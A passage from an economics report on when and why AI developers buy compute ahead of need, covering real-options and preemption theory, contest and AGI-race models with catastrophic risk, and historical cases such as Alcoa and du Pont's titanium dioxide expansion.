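This formula does not include the value of the new use. As long as the use is worth more than the later price, the developer will take it up either way, so buying early only saves the difference between the two prices. Predicting that AI will be enormously valuable is therefore not enough reason to buy chips early if they will still be for sale later.

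| Situation | Later price | Resale price | Buy now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 160 | 60 | 40% |
| Rivals' purchases make later supply dearer | 220 | 60 | 25% |
| Rivals' purchases also create a glut in resale | 220 | 20 | 40% |
| Full resale value | 160 | 100 | 0% |
| No units for sale later | none | 60 | 17% |

With full resale value, the developer loses nothing if the new use never appears, so any chance of one justifies the purchase. As McDonald and Siegel observed, waiting has no value when a firm can always recover its cost. Rental income also lowers the break-even probability, from 40% to 15% in the starting case if the developer can rent out the unit for a total of 25 before learning whether the new use will appear. An active rental market therefore makes spare compute cheaper to hold as an option but less effective as a threat to rivals. A lease with a right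 to renew can serve a similar purpose by limiting the initial commitment while protecting the developer from being shut out.

On the figures in the starting case, Zuckerberg's decision was sound if he thought the chance of another large use was above 40%. The later arrival of large language models is only weak evidence that the decision was sound, because an unsound bet with a 20% chance of success still succeeds one time in five.

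Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998) models early investment in markets with few competitors. In the model, a firm that invests early can better exploit later growth, and it gains market share because rivals stay out or produce less. When this advantage is strong, greater uncertainty encourages investment, the opposite of what the theory of waiting predicts.

A small change to the example shows that uncertainty can either lower or raise the advantage of buying now. Suppose the new use is certain to be worth 120. A developer that buys now for 100 gains 20, while one that waits gains nothing because the later price of 160 is more than the use is worth. Now suppose the use will be worth either 0 or 240, with equal probability, so the average is still 120. If the developer buys now, it either resells at a loss of 40 or gains 140, for an average gain of 50. If it waits, it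 buys only in the good case, for an average gain of 40. Uncertainty has cut the advantage of buying now from 20 to 10. But if late buyers cannot get compute at any price, the developer that waits gains nothing in either case, and uncertainty raises the advantage of buying now from 20 to 50.

Whether uncertainty about AI leads developers to stockpile compute depends on what they expect to happen to late buyers. If late buyers pay more but still get compute, a developer can wait for much of the uncertainty to resolve before buying. If late buyers get none, or if the early buyer has taken the market by then, uncertainty is a reason to order more.

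### How rivals' purchases change the calculation

In the starting case, rivals that stockpile may raise the later price, lower the resale price or do both. The later price matters to a developer only if the new use appears, and the resale price only if it does not. If rivals raise the later price by *x* and lower the resale price by *y*, buying now becomes more attractive when *px* is greater than (1 − *p*)*y*. For a developer at the 40% threshold, this happens when the resale price falls by less than two thirds of the rise in the later price.

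Two developers can therefore react to the same rival in opposite ways. If rivals push the later price up by 60 and the resale price down by 40, the advantage of buying now over waiting doubles from 30 to 60 for a developer that puts the chance of a new use at 70%. For a developer that puts the chance at 20%, buying now goes from being 20 worse than waiting to 40 worse. In the terms of preemption theory, compute purchases are strategic complements for the first developer and strategic substitutes for the second.

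It also matters whether the new use would benefit one developer or all of them. Dixit and Pindyck pointed out that a steelmaker will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody else will pay much for it. If every developer buys chips for the same expected breakthrough and it doesn't arrive, they will all have spare chips at once. A developer pursuing its own idea is safer, because others will still want its chips if the idea fails. A shared bet on AI should make developers more cautious about resale, and offers to resell compute give some evidence of whether it does.

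Resale prices matter a great deal in this example, while the firm in Dixit and Pindyck's model hardly reacted when they fell, because demand falls differently in the two cases. In their model, demand drifts, so a firm that has just expanded is unlikely to want to sell for many years. In the example, the new use either appears or does not, and if it does not, the developer may have to sell at once. Developers that fear a sudden collapse in demand for AI should therefore pay much more attention to resale prices than those that expect a gradual slowdown.

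Fear of a shortage can also produce one. Suppose there are two developers, each with a 30% chance of finding a new use, and that if either stockpiles, the later price rises from 160 to 220. The resale price stays at 60. A developer's expected gain is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival buys now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 42 | 24 |
| Developer buys now | 32 | 32 |

If each developer expects the other to wait, both wait and each gains 42, but if each expects the other to buy, both buy and each gains only 32. They can end up buying without wanting to harm each other or becoming more optimistic about AI. Because buying guarantees 32, a developer should buy if it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to buy.

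This would be escalation in the full sense, but it would be relatively easy to stop. Both developers prefer the outcome in which they both wait, so a supplier that guaranteed a later price of 160 could end the stockpiling without a treaty or a monitoring system. Reassurance alone would not be enough in the contest between established firms described earlier, because each of those firms gains by expanding while the other holds back. The self-fulfilling shortage also disappears if stockpiling creates a resale glut. If the resale price is 20 once a rival has bought, a developer gains 4 by also buying and 24 by waiting, so it waits.

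### The fear of being second

A firm that waits for information may lose its chance to a rival. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), each firm decides when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. Waiting lowers the cost but gives up profits, especially if the rival adopts first. Reinganum found that the firms adopt at different dates. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole noted that this result holds when firms commit to their dates in advance, and asked what happens when firms can react to each other.

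A hypothetical system shows the difference. It costs 120 today, 95 in one year, 75 in two, 60 in three, 49 in four and 41 in five. Its market will last ten years from today. A firm earns 16 a year if it alone has a system and 10 if both firms have one. Again ignoring interest, the second firm should buy after four years, since waiting another year would save 8 but lose 10 in earnings. It earns 60 over the remaining six years and pays 49, for a profit of 11.

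| First firm buys | Its profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 11 |
| In one year | 13 | 11 |
| In two years | 17 | 11 |
| In three years | 16 | 11 |

If the firms committed to their dates in advance, one could choose year two and earn 17 while the other settled for 11. If they can react to each other, the second firm would rather buy in year one and earn 13 than come second and earn 11. The first firm knows this and moves earlier still. The first purchase ends up a little before the end of the first year, when leading earns no more than following. Both firms then make 11, because the leader spends its extra profit of 6 on a higher price for the system.

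Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the threat of preemption makes two firms' profits equal, though the result does not generally extend to more than two firms. Buyers of compute can therefore rush to order early even when everyone knows that equipment will soon be cheaper, and the winner may end up no better off than the loser. The equipment's suppliers get much of the difference.

Rivalry can also bunch purchases together. Grenadier's 1996 study of property development, discussed in Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2000), treats each building site as an option its owner can exercise. While demand is strong, an owner gains little by building first, because its neighbor would respond at once and the two new buildings would compete for tenants. If demand weakens, the neighbor might wait, leaving whoever builds first with the market to itself for a while. Both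 owners may then rush to build just as demand is falling. A wave of data center orders would therefore be poor evidence that AI developers' forecasts had improved, since some developers might be ordering because they could see easy growth ending.

### Waiting for each other

A rival's ability to respond quickly can also discourage a firm from moving first. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that when a firm gains little by moving first, both firms may adopt a new technology late and at the same time, which leaves them better off than racing.

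Weeds examined this possibility for research. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start a project. The first to succeed wins a patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value changes at random. An active project has a constant chance of success, so the firm that starts first has an advantage only while it is alone. Starting also makes waiting less valuable for the other firm, which could now lose the patent at any time, so the other firm starts sooner. A firm that expects this response may decide not to start. Weeds compared the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end and they all begin to sprint.

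Each figure below is the patent value at which a firm would start an example project under Weeds's assumptions. The project costs 100 to start and has a constant success rate of 10% a year. The interest rate is 5%, and the firms expect no growth in the patent's value. A single firm that ignored the value of waiting would start at 150.

| Volatility of the patent's value | Single firm with no rival | First firm in a race | Second firm in a race | Both wait and start together |
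|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 167 | 359 | not stable |
| 50% | 640 | 253 | 605 | 1,066 |

At 20% volatility, rivalry removes almost all the value of waiting. The first firm starts when the patent is worth 167, just above its break-even value of 150. Both firms would prefer to start together at a much higher value, but each would gain by starting first. At 50% volatility, neither gains by starting first if it expects the other to hold back, so they can wait until the patent is worth 1,066, far longer than a firm with no rival would wait. But they could also end up in a race that starts at 253, depending on what each expects the other to do.

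Weeds found that when firms wait for each other, they start later than they would if they cooperated fully. Cooperating firms would start one project early and the other later, but competing firms delay both for fear of setting off a race. Competition can therefore make research too slow as well as too fast, at least from the firms' own point of view. This analysis excludes the risk of an accident, which some models of the AI race include in the payoffs.

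AI companies are already racing, but the mutual delay that Weeds described could still apply to each large increase in scale. A developer might put off a training run ten times larger than the last if it thought that announcing it would lead every rival to order one too. This requires rivals to notice and respond quickly. Secrecy and equipment that takes years to arrive both make moving first more attractive, because rivals take longer to follow. Weeds also left out the advantage that AI developers gain from their past work, and a head start that grows over time makes it harder for rivals to stay level.

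### Deciding how much as well as when

Most models of investment timing fix the size of the project. Huisman and Kort (2009), in *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty*, let firms choose both timing and size. A single firm that faces more uncertainty then invests later but builds more, so an outsider would see a long pause followed by an unusually large order. For example, if the price falls in a straight line as output rises, and interest and the cost of delay are both 5%, increasing volatility from 20% to 40% makes the firm wait until the market is about twice as strong and then build about 30% more.

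With two firms, the leader has another reason to build big. In the 2015 version of their model, Huisman and Kort found that a large first investment makes the second firm enter later and build less. Greater uncertainty makes the leader more likely to use this strategy, because the second firm already has a reason to wait and the leader only has to strengthen it. The leader may gain several years alone in the market. That is a more modest aim than the permanent deterrence Spence and Dixit described, and a more believable one for compute.

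Early competition over capacity may also be a poor guide to how an industry will look later. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2008) models firms that add and remove capacity in large steps. It finds that a race to preempt rivals, with excess capacity in the short run, is often followed by coordinated capacity in the long run. For AI, though, the years of excess capacity could matter more than the long-run outcome, because a temporary surplus of compute may be enough to train much more capable models.

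### Which parts of compute reward haste

The conditions that favor buying early do not apply equally to everything a developer buys.

| Condition | Favors | Where it applies to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Late buyers pay much more or get nothing | buying now | grid connections and large transformers, which take years to obtain |
| The product improves quickly for the same price | waiting | chips |
| The owner can resell or rent out a surplus | buying now | general-purpose chips, unless many developers sell at once |
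| Moving first gives a long period alone | buying now | large sites, especially if rivals learn of them late |
| Rivals would notice and follow at once | waiting | publicly announced jumps in the scale of training |

A developer that followed the theory would secure land and power well ahead of need but order many of its chips later, because idle chips cost more to hold than empty buildings of the same value. Hood's account of how Microsoft times its chip orders fits this pattern.

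Reserving power ahead of need does not speed up AI research until someone installs chips, and a developer could hold an empty site through a slowdown at moderate cost. But a region can run out of grid connections, so rivals cannot wait for the next generation of chips before deciding whether they want a connection. Developers trying to keep their options open are therefore likely to compete hardest for sites and power, years before they know what the compute will be for.

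## Models and simulations of the AI investment race

Economists developed the theories of preemption and options to study investment in factories, patents and property, mostly with one or two firms in mind. Several models from 2025 and 2026 cover AI directly. Many of them assume that a few developers will win most of the market, so in them each developer spends partly to take business that would otherwise go to its rivals.

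### Spending to win a fixed prize

In the simplest contest, *n* firms spend money to win a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The firm keeps spending until this equals one dollar. If all the firms are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends

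*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Number of firms | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Four firms together therefore spend 75 to win a prize of 100. Their spending doesn't make the prize larger, so they would do better to spend almost nothing and draw lots.

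This waste can arise even when each firm would respond to a rival's extra purchase by buying less. A firm's best spending is √(*VY*) − *Y*, where *V* is the prize and *Y* is its rivals' total spending. As in the earlier contest for a single prize, the firm's best spending rises with its rivals' spending only up to a point, here a quarter of the prize. With four equal firms, each firm's rivals already spend 56.25. If they spent 10 more, the firm's best response would be to cut its own spending from 18.75 to about 15. A larger prize, however, makes every firm spend more.

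### The BIS model of overinvestment

Spending on AI also builds something useful, so the prize is not really fixed. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) accounts for this in its model. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published it as a working paper in July 2026. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and commit capital that pays off only if AI proves productive enough. They finance this investment partly with debt and partly through circular deals. In a typical circular deal, a chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer, which promises to buy the chipmaker's chips.

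Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of their investment is excess. If demand is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient level, and two-thirds is excess.

The elasticity of demand affects how much of a firm's gain from buying compute comes from its rivals. In a simple example, four equal firms share revenue of 100 in proportion to their compute. One firm buys more, raising the industry's total compute by 1% and its own share from 25% to about 25.7%. If customers respond strongly to the extra supply and total revenue rises by 0.8, the firm gains 0.95, most of it new revenue. If total revenue rises by only 0.2, the firm still gains 0.79, but 0.59 of that comes from its rivals. The firm has almost as much reason to buy in the second case, though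 the industry gains only a quarter as much.

Early commitment makes a bust more likely because firms take on obligations before they know what AI will earn. Suppose the industry's revenue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. If firms owe 60, they have a 30% chance of falling short. If a rush for a head start leads them to owe 90, the chance rises to 45% with the same technology. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, larger booms also end in deeper busts. AI hardware is specialized, so struggling firms have to sell it at very low prices, and their losses grow with their debts. One firm's failure can then spread through the sector's financial links, especially if those links are concentrated.

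Moving chips between AI uses helps little if overall demand for AI falls short. The model therefore applies best when developers all bet on the same breakthrough.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used the model to compare two outcomes for different amounts of investment committed between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI earns its full expected revenue. In the second, productivity is 50% lower and investors withdraw some of their financing. The sector's surplus after investment and debt costs falls as competition drives investment up, and it can turn negative in the bad scenarios. The report also warned that shortages of power, chips and grid equipment may worsen overinvestment, because companies try to secure future capacity through long contracts. Such contracts are similar to buying compute ahead of need, but the report did not estimate the size of their effect.

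The figure of 1.5 is probably too high if many developers can prosper side by side, because each then has less to gain by outspending the rest. The efficient level reflects the economic returns to AI, not the pace at which developers could build it safely. Like the simple contest, the model can show that firms collectively buy too much, but it does not show that one firm's order causes the next.

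### The same spending as a forecast

A company might also spend heavily because it has good reason to expect AI to be very productive. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked how large a rise in productivity would justify the spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They assumed that the companies' last dollar of investment just breaks even.

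In their model, an industry's best stock of capital is proportional to its productivity, so if productivity doubles, firms should double their capital. The five companies' capex was $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assumed that this only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, which implies a starting stock of $620 billion. Using company forecasts for 2026 and their own estimates for 2027, they put total capex from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. If the stock grows to *m* times its original size in the first year, and the companies then replace what wears out for three more years, their total investment is

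620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75*m*) = 2,452

This gives *m* ≈ 2.7, which means the companies are acting as though AI had made their capital 2.7 times as productive. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast or an estimate when the paper came out in June 2026, so cuts to planned spending would lower *m*.

Wachter and Wachter accepted that this measures managers' beliefs, which could be wrong. They also noted that firms in a winner-take-all race can each invest for a larger share than they can all obtain. To see how much this might matter, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains were 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. All of these are high, but the differences between them suggest that a common advance in technology is not the only cause. Oracle started from capex of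 only $5 billion and probably expects to gain market share as well as productivity.

Wachter and Wachter also model a reason to buy ahead that doesn't depend on rivals. In their model, productivity has a 50% chance of jumping by another factor of 2.7 in each of two years, starting in 2028. Firms must choose their capital before they know whether a jump will happen. In the version where firms can adjust at once, the best capital stock rises 78% as soon as the chance appears, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If neither jump happens, it falls back to $1,763 billion, leaving firms with a surplus of about $1,200 billion, or 68% of the new best stock.

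A sensible firm can therefore end up with far too much compute without racing anyone. But the size of the jump comes from the same spending that the model is meant to explain, so the model is not independent evidence that the companies' bets are sound.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Both readings can be partly true. If actual investment were 1.5 times the efficient amount, Wachter and Wachter's formula would imply a productivity gain of about 1.9 instead of 2.7. If it were three times the efficient amount, the implied gain would be only 1.2. This calculation is rough because the two models define investment differently, but it shows how much of the apparent optimism about AI could come from rivalry.

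The companies' internal plans would be the most direct evidence. If four developers each justify their spending by expecting 40% of the same market, the expected shares add up to 160%, and some of the developers must get less than they expect. If the shares add up to about 100%, it is more plausible that the spending reflects forecasts of demand. Developers rarely publish such plans, though lenders and investors may see several of them.

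Share prices provide a public test of how investors interpret an unexpectedly large compute purchase by one developer. Its rivals' shares should rise if investors conclude that AI is worth more than they thought, and fall if they think the buyer will take its rivals' customers. The test works best when the announcement reveals little else, because other news, such as strong sales figures, would also move prices.

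A rival's departure would also help show whether firms are racing or only building to meet forecast demand, provided the rival left for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. In the simple contest, if one of four firms drops out, the other three each spend more, but total spending falls from 75 to 66.7. If the firms were only meeting forecast demand, the remaining three would eventually replace all the capacity the fourth had planned.

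Profits alone are harder to interpret, because they depend partly on luck. Comparing them with how much customers use AI would help. If customers use as much as developers expected but the industry still fails to cover its costs, a likely explanation is that racing led developers to overbuild. If customers use less than expected, developers were too optimistic or unlucky, whether or not they were racing.

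### How quickly a new model loses its place

Developers may also feel pressure to hold spare compute because their products go out of date quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked each model version's share of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between AI models, from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical leading version lost half its share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

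A version can lose market share without losing much revenue. The OpenRouter marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and how quickly a version loses share depends on what they use AI for. Leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but did not lose share in translation.

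What a developer learns from building one version of a model outlasts that version, because it carries over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year. Servers last longer still, losing value at roughly a tenth of the rate of the versions they run. A developer with spare servers can start on a replacement as soon as a rival overtakes it, while one that has to order power and buildings may miss several generations of models. Fast obsolescence therefore gives developers a reason to keep compute in reserve, though Zhang and colleagues did not test whether developers do so.

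By these estimates, a large developer that released nothing new while its rivals continued would lose share on this marketplace at a rate of about 87% a year. If every developer of proprietary models stopped together, each would still lose share at about 41% a year to models whose weights anyone can download, assuming those kept improving at the same pace.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers invest too little in better models, which seems to contradict the BIS result. Improving a model takes profit from rivals, which encourages a developer to invest too much, but it also benefits customers by more than they pay, which encourages the developer to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the first effect was 74% as large as the second, holding rivals' strategies fixed.

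Developers then respond to each other in a game about when to release new models. A planner maximizing the total benefit would release models more often than competing developers do, and a cartel would release them less often. This holds at every release cost where the game has a stable outcome without developers randomizing.

Rungcharoenkitkul studied capital spending financed with debt, while Zhang and colleagues studied improvements in models and left out financial crises and catastrophic accidents. Developers could therefore be building too many data centers while improving their models more slowly than is best for their customers. Neither result shows how fast developers should improve their models if more capable models are dangerous.

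### Does a shared catastrophe slow anyone down?

Some models of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) focus on the risk of catastrophe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argued that even a very large risk of catastrophe will not make competitors wait if everyone would suffer equally.

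Tan supposed that two players can deploy AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the player prefers. The player prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/π. Suppose the cost is 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player then prefers to lead if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Tan used the term "suicide region" for the range where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

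The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with one particular alternative, in which the rival deploys at the same moment and just as safely. Changing what happens when the player waits changes the result:

| If the player waits | Value above which it deploys, if a catastrophe costs 100 | The same, if a catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys at once, with an 80% chance of safety | 12.5 | 12.5 |
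| The rival deploys later, with a 90% chance of safety | 25 | 37.5 |
| Nobody deploys | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The rival deploys at once, with a 70% chance of safety | 0 | any value |

The first row is the only case where the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether to wait or go first. If waiting gives the rival time to make AGI safer, or if the rival would also hold back, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait. If the rival is more careless, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to go first, an effect Tan derived and called the "saviour premium". A developer that trusts only its own safety work may therefore race harder the more it fears a disaster.

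Tan's result therefore depends on the belief that someone will deploy AGI now, whatever the player does. He defended this assumption by pointing out that the race is already under way. He contrasted his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to race at all and restraint can be stable if the catastrophe is severe enough. Tan also accepted that reliable monitoring could restore caution if it showed that the rival was far from ready, but it might trigger a rushed deployment if it showed that the rival was close. A rival with a large stock of unused chips would find it harder to prove that it was far from ready.

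### More resources, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

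Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into both safety and speed. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, and extra resources make it more dangerous. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that such firms race "because other firms are racing" and would suffer from a catastrophe even if they stayed out of the race.

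Of these models, this one most directly supports the claim that compute speeds up AI development. But it takes each firm's resources as given and does not explain why a firm would buy more than it needs. It also assumes that every firm receives extra resources and uses them to work on AGI, so the result does not apply to orders that only take chips from other developers, or to compute held in reserve.

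The model contains escalation in speed rather than in purchases. Speed is a strategic complement, so if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can benefit. A large stock of spare compute could weaken such a commitment, because the firm holding it could speed up again quickly.

### A single planner and a room of players

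Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has no competing developers, so it helps to show how much investment AI's expected value could justify without a race. A single planner runs the model's economy for the benefit of consumers. Investment pays for chips, data centers and research, which increase the compute available for training and running AI. AI then automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment.

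An optional part of *GATE* makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require. Its designers expected this to reduce investment and slow automation, compared with perfect foresight. In Wachter and Wachter's model, an uncertain jump in productivity led firms to hold 78% more capital, because the possible jump also raised average productivity. If firms knew for certain that productivity would rise by that average amount, they would want about 85% more capital, so the uncertainty itself slightly reduces investment in this model too.

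Role-playing games provide older and less rigorous evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. In sessions held between 2020 and 2024, players usually ended up racing each other and tried to accumulate compute, researchers and data. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it.

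These are the recollections of three facilitators, and the game's designers had set up race-like conditions. The sessions show that people readily see compute as something to accumulate in that setting, but the results cannot be used to estimate how much real companies buy in response to each other.

### The missing stock of unused compute

Judging by their published descriptions, none of these models treats unused compute as a separate variable. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms use all their capital, even when they built it for a jump that never comes. GATE's planner divides compute between training and running AI, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Rungcharoenkitkul's model comes closest to stockpiling because its firms can commit too much capital too early, but a firm can overinvest while using all its equipment,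 or keep idle equipment as a sensible reserve.

The simple contest model leaves out compute that firms already own, which affects how much more they buy. Suppose four firms compete for a prize of 100, compute costs 1 a unit, and each firm has already paid for 10 units. Each still wants 18.75 units in total, so it buys only 8.75 more. In this example, stockpiling makes some spending happen earlier but doesn't increase the total.

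Now suppose only one firm has a stock, of 30 units, and has no other use for it. It puts all 30 into the contest. The other three firms each buy about 16.4 units instead of 18.75, and total compute rises from 75 to about 79, which speeds up the race a little. If the first firm could rent out its compute for more than about 78% of what new compute costs, it would rent some of it out instead, and the effect would be smaller.

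A stock of compute can have a larger effect on the decision to deploy. Suppose a player in Tan's example has already spent 6 of the 10 that deployment costs. Only the remaining 4 affects its choice, so the value at which it prefers to lead falls from 12.5 to 5. Buying ahead would then make early deployment more tempting, even if it did not change what the rival bought.

These calculations leave out most of what makes a reserve distinctive. Its owner can keep it idle, rent it out, serve customers with it or suddenly use it to train a much larger AI model, and rivals may not know how big it is. Without a model of the race that includes these features, the claims that a reserve makes rivals buy more and makes a pause harder to keep remain unproved. Rivals might order more compute if they fear a hidden reserve, but a pause might be easier to accept if the reserve is visible and its owner could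 rent it out.

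## Studies of other industries that built ahead of demand

None of the race models treats unused compute as a separate stock, but court files and economists' data show how rivals responded when firms in older industries built smelters, chemical plants and cables ahead of demand. Rivals mostly held back where one firm had a large advantage in size or cost, or where a local market had room for few competitors. Much of the early building was done for ordinary business reasons rather than to deter rivals.

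### Aluminum

Patents gave the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) control of aluminum production in the United States until 1909, and unlawful contracts helped it keep that control until 1912. Some of its contracts barred power companies from supplying electricity to any other aluminum maker. From 1912 to 1934, Alcoa was the country's only producer of new aluminum. Its annual output grew about 10% a year over that period, from less than 42 million pounds at two plants to about 327 million pounds at five.

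The US government sued to break up Alcoa. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand assumed that the company had done nothing morally wrong after 1912, but he still ruled that it had monopolized the market, because nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He could think of no better way to exclude newcomers than to take each new opportunity as it opened. The Supreme Court approved the decision the following year.

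Alcoa built early, but there is no sign that much of its capacity stood idle. Its output grew almost eightfold, and Hand remarked that idle plant is difficult and expensive to keep. He mentioned one or two failed attempts to enter the industry but did not examine why they failed. A newcomer also needed a great deal of cheap electricity, and the threat of imports probably limited the price it could charge. The case is good evidence that a dominant firm can leave newcomers no room in the market for decades by keeping up with demand, but poor evidence that spare capacity deters them.

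The government also accused Alcoa of buying waterpower sites and deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminum, to keep them from others. The trial judge believed executives' testimony that the purchases were for future needs. The appeal court accepted that finding, even though Alcoa had not fully used some of the sites. A purchase was innocent if Alcoa honestly believed it would need the site. This account comes from *In the Matter of E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Company* (1980), a later ruling by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency. An AI developer that reserves power years ahead could make the same defense, which would be just as hard to disprove.

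### Titanium dioxide

Du Pont, the company in the FTC's case, made titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. Its rivals used a costlier ore or an older, dirtier process. Around 1970, the price of the costlier ore jumped and new pollution rules threatened the older process. Du Pont's cost advantage rose from 22% to as much as 44%, according to the lecture slides *Market Foreclosure*. In 1972 du Pont had 30% of the market and planned to take nearly all future growth by enlarging its plants and building a big new one at De Lisle, Mississippi. It aimed for a 56% share by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985.

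Demand then slumped, and in 1975 du Pont's managers compared building the new plant with just maintaining the company's market share. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides on the economist Pankaj Ghemawat's analysis, includes their projections. Ghemawat first published on the case in 1984.

| Plan | Du Pont's share in 1985 | Rivals' expansion, 1975–1981 | Du Pont's discounted cash flow, 1975–1984 |
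|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the plant | 43% | 160,000 tons | $14 million |
| Open it in late 1978 | under 55% | 110,000 tons | $53 million |
| Open it at the end of 1979 | 55% | 50,000 tons | $73 million |

On these projections, du Pont evidently expected its rivals to add 110,000 fewer tons of capacity if it opened the 150,000-ton plant in 1979 instead of postponing it. If the plans differed in nothing else, rivals would build about 73 fewer tons for every 100 tons that du Pont built, and the industry's capacity would still rise by 40,000 tons.

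Announcing a plant to discourage rivals can also make it harder for the company to cancel. Du Pont announced its plant in 1974, and its staff thought the publicity had made competitors hesitate. They feared that canceling would give du Pont "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise" and make it customers' least favored supplier. Du Pont went ahead partly for this reason, and by late 1977 it had spent $142 million. The FTC accepted that these sunk costs and customers' expectations were legitimate reasons to finish the plant, even if it then stood idle for a year.

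The FTC's lawyers argued that du Pont's expansion, early announcements, low prices and refusal to license its process together amounted to an attempt to monopolize the market. They did not argue that du Pont had built more than it expected to sell. The commissioners found a "remarkably clear blueprint" for capturing the growth in demand, but they dismissed the complaint because the plant was an efficient size and matched reasonable forecasts, and nobody had shown that du Pont priced below cost. The commissioners also distinguished the case from Spence's model, in which firms hold excess capacity in reserve. False announcements, prices below cost or contracts that locked in customers might have changed the result.

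A lawful plan can still be preemptive. Ghemawat used du Pont's projections to examine whether low costs alone would have justified the plant. Du Pont projected that long-run prices would be about 3% higher if it built the plant, so Ghemawat recalculated the plan without that increase. If du Pont required a return below 13.2% a year, building was better than postponing even without the higher prices. If it required more than 19.6%, postponing was better even with them. The expected price increase therefore determined the better choice only if the required return was between those two figures.

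The slides conclude that it almost certainly did, because the safest corporate bonds then paid 7.3% to 8.8%. That is too confident, since a risky plant has to earn more than a safe bond and the bond yield is no measure of how much more. A du Pont manager also gave the FTC a different reason for the price gap. He testified that if du Pont held back, its competitors would eventually all build at once and the glut would lower prices. The staff had simply extended the gap to later years by formula.

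Ghemawat also modeled why a larger firm might be keener to build than a smaller one. In a made-up market of this kind, customers want 5.5 units and will pay up to 10 for each. Production costs nothing once a plant exists. One firm owns 3 units of capacity and the other 2, and either could add a plant of 1 unit. If the firms then compete on price, their expected revenues are:

| Who builds | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Total |
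|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| The larger firm | 35 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| The smaller firm | 25 | 25 | 50 |

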